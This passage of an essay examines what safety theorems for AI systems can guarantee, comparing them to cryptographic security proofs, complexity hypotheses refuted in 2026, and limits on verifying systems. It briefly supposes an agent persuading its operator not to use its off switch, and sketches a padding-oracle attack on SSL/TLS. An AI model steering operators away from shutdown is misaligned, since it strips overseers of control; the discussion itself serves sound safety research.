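The factoring example includes a trick useful for testing AI systems. Suppose one in a million products of two primes is easy to factor, and this is too many for the scheme to be safe. A solver given one random product will almost always fail to factor it, so the challenge won't expose the weakness. Naor instead publishes a random condition that many products meet and lets the solver choose any of them. If a hundred million products meet it, about a hundred of those are easy, and the solver needs to factor only one.

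Random tests of a reward model miss rare errors in the same way. A tester who can choose the situation is much more likely to find one, particularly with an optimiser. However, people checking an alleged error have to agree on the right score, whereas anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers.

The assumption in the last row of the table is that for every program that produces such pairs, there is another that also produces the secret. Showing a program that produces the pairs doesn't refute this, because the other program may exist even if no one has found it. The debate theorems in alignment rely on a similar assumption, that an honest debater has a stable argument for the true answer. If she doesn't find one, there may be none, or she may have overlooked it.

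Naor considers a security proof interesting if it starts from an assumption that someone could efficiently refute and derives a property that no one could. The vase theorem, which derives "this robot never breaks a vase" from a premise about the robot's detector, is useful for a similar reason. We can refute the premise with a photograph that the detector gets wrong, without waiting for the robot to break a vase.

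A premise has to be independent of the conclusion as well as testable, and these need separate checks. The claim that Alice's signature scheme is secure is testable, because one forged signature would refute it, but a proof of the scheme's security that assumed this claim would be circular.

### Attacks that the definition left out

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), Koblitz and Menezes reviewed fifteen years of their own critiques of security "proofs" (their quotation marks). One group of problems comes from deficient descriptions of protocols, and their examples include Bluetooth. If a description omits a step that real devices have to perform, the theorem is about a different protocol from the one in use.

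Another group comes from inadequate definitions of security. A definition might cover only an attacker who sees encrypted messages and tries to read them. Real attackers can also measure how long a chip takes or how much power it draws, and these side channels may reveal the key. Koblitz and Menezes also discuss padding in SSL/TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. Some encryption methods work on blocks of a fixed length, so the sender fills up the last block with padding. If a server reacts differently to faulty padding than to other errors, an attacker can send it many altered messages and work out the original text from its reactions, without breaking the cipher.

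In both cases, the theorem can be true and its stated premises can hold, but the attacker still succeeds because the conclusion covers less than people wanted. A theorem that an agent never disables its off switch has the same weakness if the agent can persuade its operator not to use the switch.

A proof can also lose too much of its premise's strength to be useful. Most security proofs show how to turn an attack on the scheme into a solution of the hard problem. Suppose this conversion multiplies the attack's running time by 2⁴⁰, and solving the hard problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps. The theorem then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, which a laptop can carry out within an hour. The multiplier plays a similar role to ρ in debate, determining how much of the premise's strength carries over to the conclusion.

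Cryptographers still use proofs despite the critics' examples. Goldwasser and Kalai write that "without proofs of security, cryptographic constructs offer no guarantees whatsoever" and that there would be no basis for comparing them. The examples are mainly reasons to read the definitions, calculate the losses, and keep attacking a scheme after someone has proved it secure.

### Three premises fall and one is proved

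Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, also relies heavily on conditional theorems. In October 2026, AI models settled several of those theorems' assumptions.

The 3SUM problem asks whether three of n given numbers add up to 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis says that no method reduces the exponent 2. A similar hypothesis says that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. It solves the two problems in about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, which is enough because the hypotheses excluded any reduction in the exponent. For a million numbers, the smaller 3SUM exponent reduces the number of steps by only about 1%, and enormous constant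 factors wipe out that saving.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams listed some hypotheses that their method did not affect, including the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that this hypothesis says the time needed to decide whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true grows exponentially with the number of variables. Three weeks later, OpenAI refuted it too, with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly and a proof in Lean. Anthropic followed with a paper. Simpler arguments for both refutations soon appeared. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gives one for the earlier refutation, and Cook (2026) reports one for the exponential time hypothesis in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

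The Unique Games Conjecture, by contrast, was proved. It says that for a certain family of puzzles, it is NP-hard even to distinguish those that are almost completely solvable from those that are almost completely unsolvable. Many theorems had assumed the conjecture to show that nobody can efficiently improve on the standard approximations for whole classes of optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof, which also came with a Lean version.

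| Earlier conditional theorem | Premise | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two branching structures, such as folded RNA molecules, takes about n³ steps | Shortest paths take about n³ steps | A faster method |
| Finding three points on a line among n points takes about n² steps | 3SUM takes about n² steps | An open question |
| Finding k mutual friends among n people takes roughly as long as trying every group of k | The exponential time hypothesis | An open question |
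| No fast method guarantees more than about 87.8% of the best way to split a network in two | The Unique Games Conjecture | An established result, unless P = NP |

P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few experts believe. For the network problem, known as Max Cut, the conjecture is no longer needed, because OpenAI also released a direct proof.

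All four theorems are still valid. "If 3SUM takes n² steps, then so does finding three points on a line" is a correct implication, but with a false premise it gives no information about how long finding the points takes. The reduction inside the proof still works as a method for translating one problem into another. Comparing RNA molecules got faster because researchers already knew how to translate that problem into shortest paths. A faster way to solve 3SUM doesn't help find three points on a line, because the known reduction only translates 3SUM into the points problem. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result a great success for the field, since "reductions are also algorithms".

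A safety proof similarly keeps some of its value if a premise is shown to be false, because developers know which guarantees to withdraw and the rest of the proof may work with a different premise. Complexity theorists gained faster algorithms when their assumptions failed, but developers gain nothing comparable when a safety premise fails, and they may learn of the failure from an accident.

Assumptions can also fail together. In October 2026, a single new algorithm refuted the hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths, along with several other hypotheses, because researchers had linked them all to one problem about triangles in networks. Many had considered that problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. Alignment theorems share premises too, particularly about the accuracy of learned components, so five guarantees that all assume an accurate reward model don't provide five independent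 layers of protection.

Expert opinion was a poor guide. Many complexity theorists had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, according to Aaronson, but it was true.

A premise can also be false without any practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the algorithm offers no practical speedup. Naor avoids this problem by stating assumptions with a definite problem size, time limit and probability of success. For example, the new algorithm doesn't refute the statement that no method can solve every such formula with 1,000 variables in 2⁵⁰ steps. The same approach would help in alignment, where a figure for the error with the amount of data developers have is more useful than a guarantee that the error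 tends to zero with more data.

### Why no checker works for every system

Premises matter more because, as computability theory shows, no program can examine any given AI system and decide whether it is safe. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on the program's own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The decider would be wrong about that program.

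The result carries over to safety by a short reduction. For any program P, we can build a robot that runs P in its memory without moving, and breaks a vase if and only if P stops. A checker that could decide for every robot whether it will ever break a vase could therefore decide for every program whether it stops, which is impossible. Großmann cites a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about harm from sufficiently general AI systems.

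However, developers only need a proof for the robot they are building, not a checker that works for every robot, and they can choose a design that makes a proof possible. A robot without an arm is easy to certify, for example. A more useful example is the seL4 kernel, which engineers wrote so that they could prove it correct. A checker can also answer "don't know", as many neural network verifiers do, and developers can then deploy only what it approves.

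Real machines have finite memory, so in principle a checker could follow one until it stops or returns to an earlier state. The problem is then decidable but still difficult, because the number of possible states doubles with every bit of memory.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) argues that no certification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable when alignment has to hold over open-ended inputs, although any two of these are possible. A sound procedure never approves a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the system. An exact solver is sound and complete but can take exponentially long. A fast method that covers a limited range of inputs is sound and tractable. A procedure that approves every system is complete and tractable.

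Part of the argument relies on undecidability and on the NP-completeness of verifying ordinary neural networks. Agarwal notes that only the NP-completeness result applies to today's language models, because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision.

Suppose a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is above some threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.06 is misaligned, but it behaves differently from one with a threshold of 0.04 only when x is between those values. If a tester tries x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, every aligned system gives the same nine answers as the misaligned one. This evidence can't distinguish them, so a tester who must never approve a misaligned system has to reject all the aligned ones.

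This is correct for a tester who sees only outputs. But someone who can read the system's code can compare θ with 0.05 and get the right answer immediately, so the example has a sound, complete and tractable procedure. Agarwal's second barrier therefore needs the additional premise that the verifier can't use the system's internals. That premise is realistic for a language model whose billions of weights nobody can interpret, but much less so for systems designed to be readable.

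Agarwal's experiment has a similar gap. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units, which should output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A fast verifier certified up to 49% of that region and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the three-way choice, but a computer could check this network exactly in a fraction of a second. Each unit switches on along a straight line, 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. Exact checking stays fast for larger networks with two inputs and one layer, because the number of pieces grows only with the square of the number of units.

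Worst-case results rule out a universal verification procedure. Großmann, who is pessimistic about alignment in general, accepts that they don't make every restricted system hard to verify. Anyone who wants a guarantee therefore has to restrict the system, the inputs or the property, and each restriction becomes an assumption about what people will build and how they will use it.

A system that learns what people want also depends on premises. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that assistance games move the gap between what people do and what they ought to do into the assumption that human values form a utility function. Spizzirri considers this assumption false because values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, a view that goes back to the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Even if Berlin was right, a narrower premise can be true, because people can want their vases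 intact without having worked out how to trade liberty against equality.

### Strong premises as a research tool

A theorem whose premises nobody can currently meet can still be useful before anyone builds the system. Writing a proof forces researchers to state their assumptions, which others can then remove one at a time. For example, the simple theorem in the off-switch game led others to find that the human also has to know what the AI knows, an assumption few people would have listed at the start.

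Separate premises also let researchers divide the work. Specialists in human judgment can study whether supervisors notice bad proposals while engineers test sensors, and neither group has to understand the whole system. Researchers can also use the list to decide which premise to work on first. Suppose that nine premises are 99% likely and a tenth is only 80% likely. The doubts add up to 29%, so the theorem supports a confidence of 71%. Proving the nine good premises would raise this to 80%, but improving the weak one to 99% would raise it to 90%.

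Testers can also use a proof to decide what to skip. In the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined, a tester who had read the proofs could have started with the code those proofs didn't cover.

Critics reply that such theorems can create false confidence, and the same arithmetic shows how. The engineers who were 90% confident had counted only the premises on their list. If there is a 30% chance that the list omits something that will fail, the theorem supports only 60% confidence. No proof provides that 30% estimate, and people easily treat an unquantified risk as zero. The side-channel and padding attacks exploited omissions of this kind.

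More people also read a theorem's conclusion than its conditions. Someone who reads that an agent is "provably corrigible" may never see what the theorem assumes. If managers then cut back on testing because they have a proof, the theorem will have made the system less safe.

A proof may depend on premises that nobody listed, which is a good reason to keep testing the whole system after proving something about it, since tests can expose those premises. It is a weaker reason to stop proving theorems, because testing relies on assumptions too. It is unknown how often proofs mislead people in alignment, and hardly anyone has deployed a system because of a proof about it.

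Agarwal suggests a partial remedy, which is that anyone who makes a safety claim should state which property they gave up, what the guarantee covers and what it doesn't. The makers of the vase robot would have to replace "never breaks a vase" with something like "about a 1% chance of a breakage per year, in homes like those in our million photographs, provided that nobody moves a vase into the arm's path after the check".
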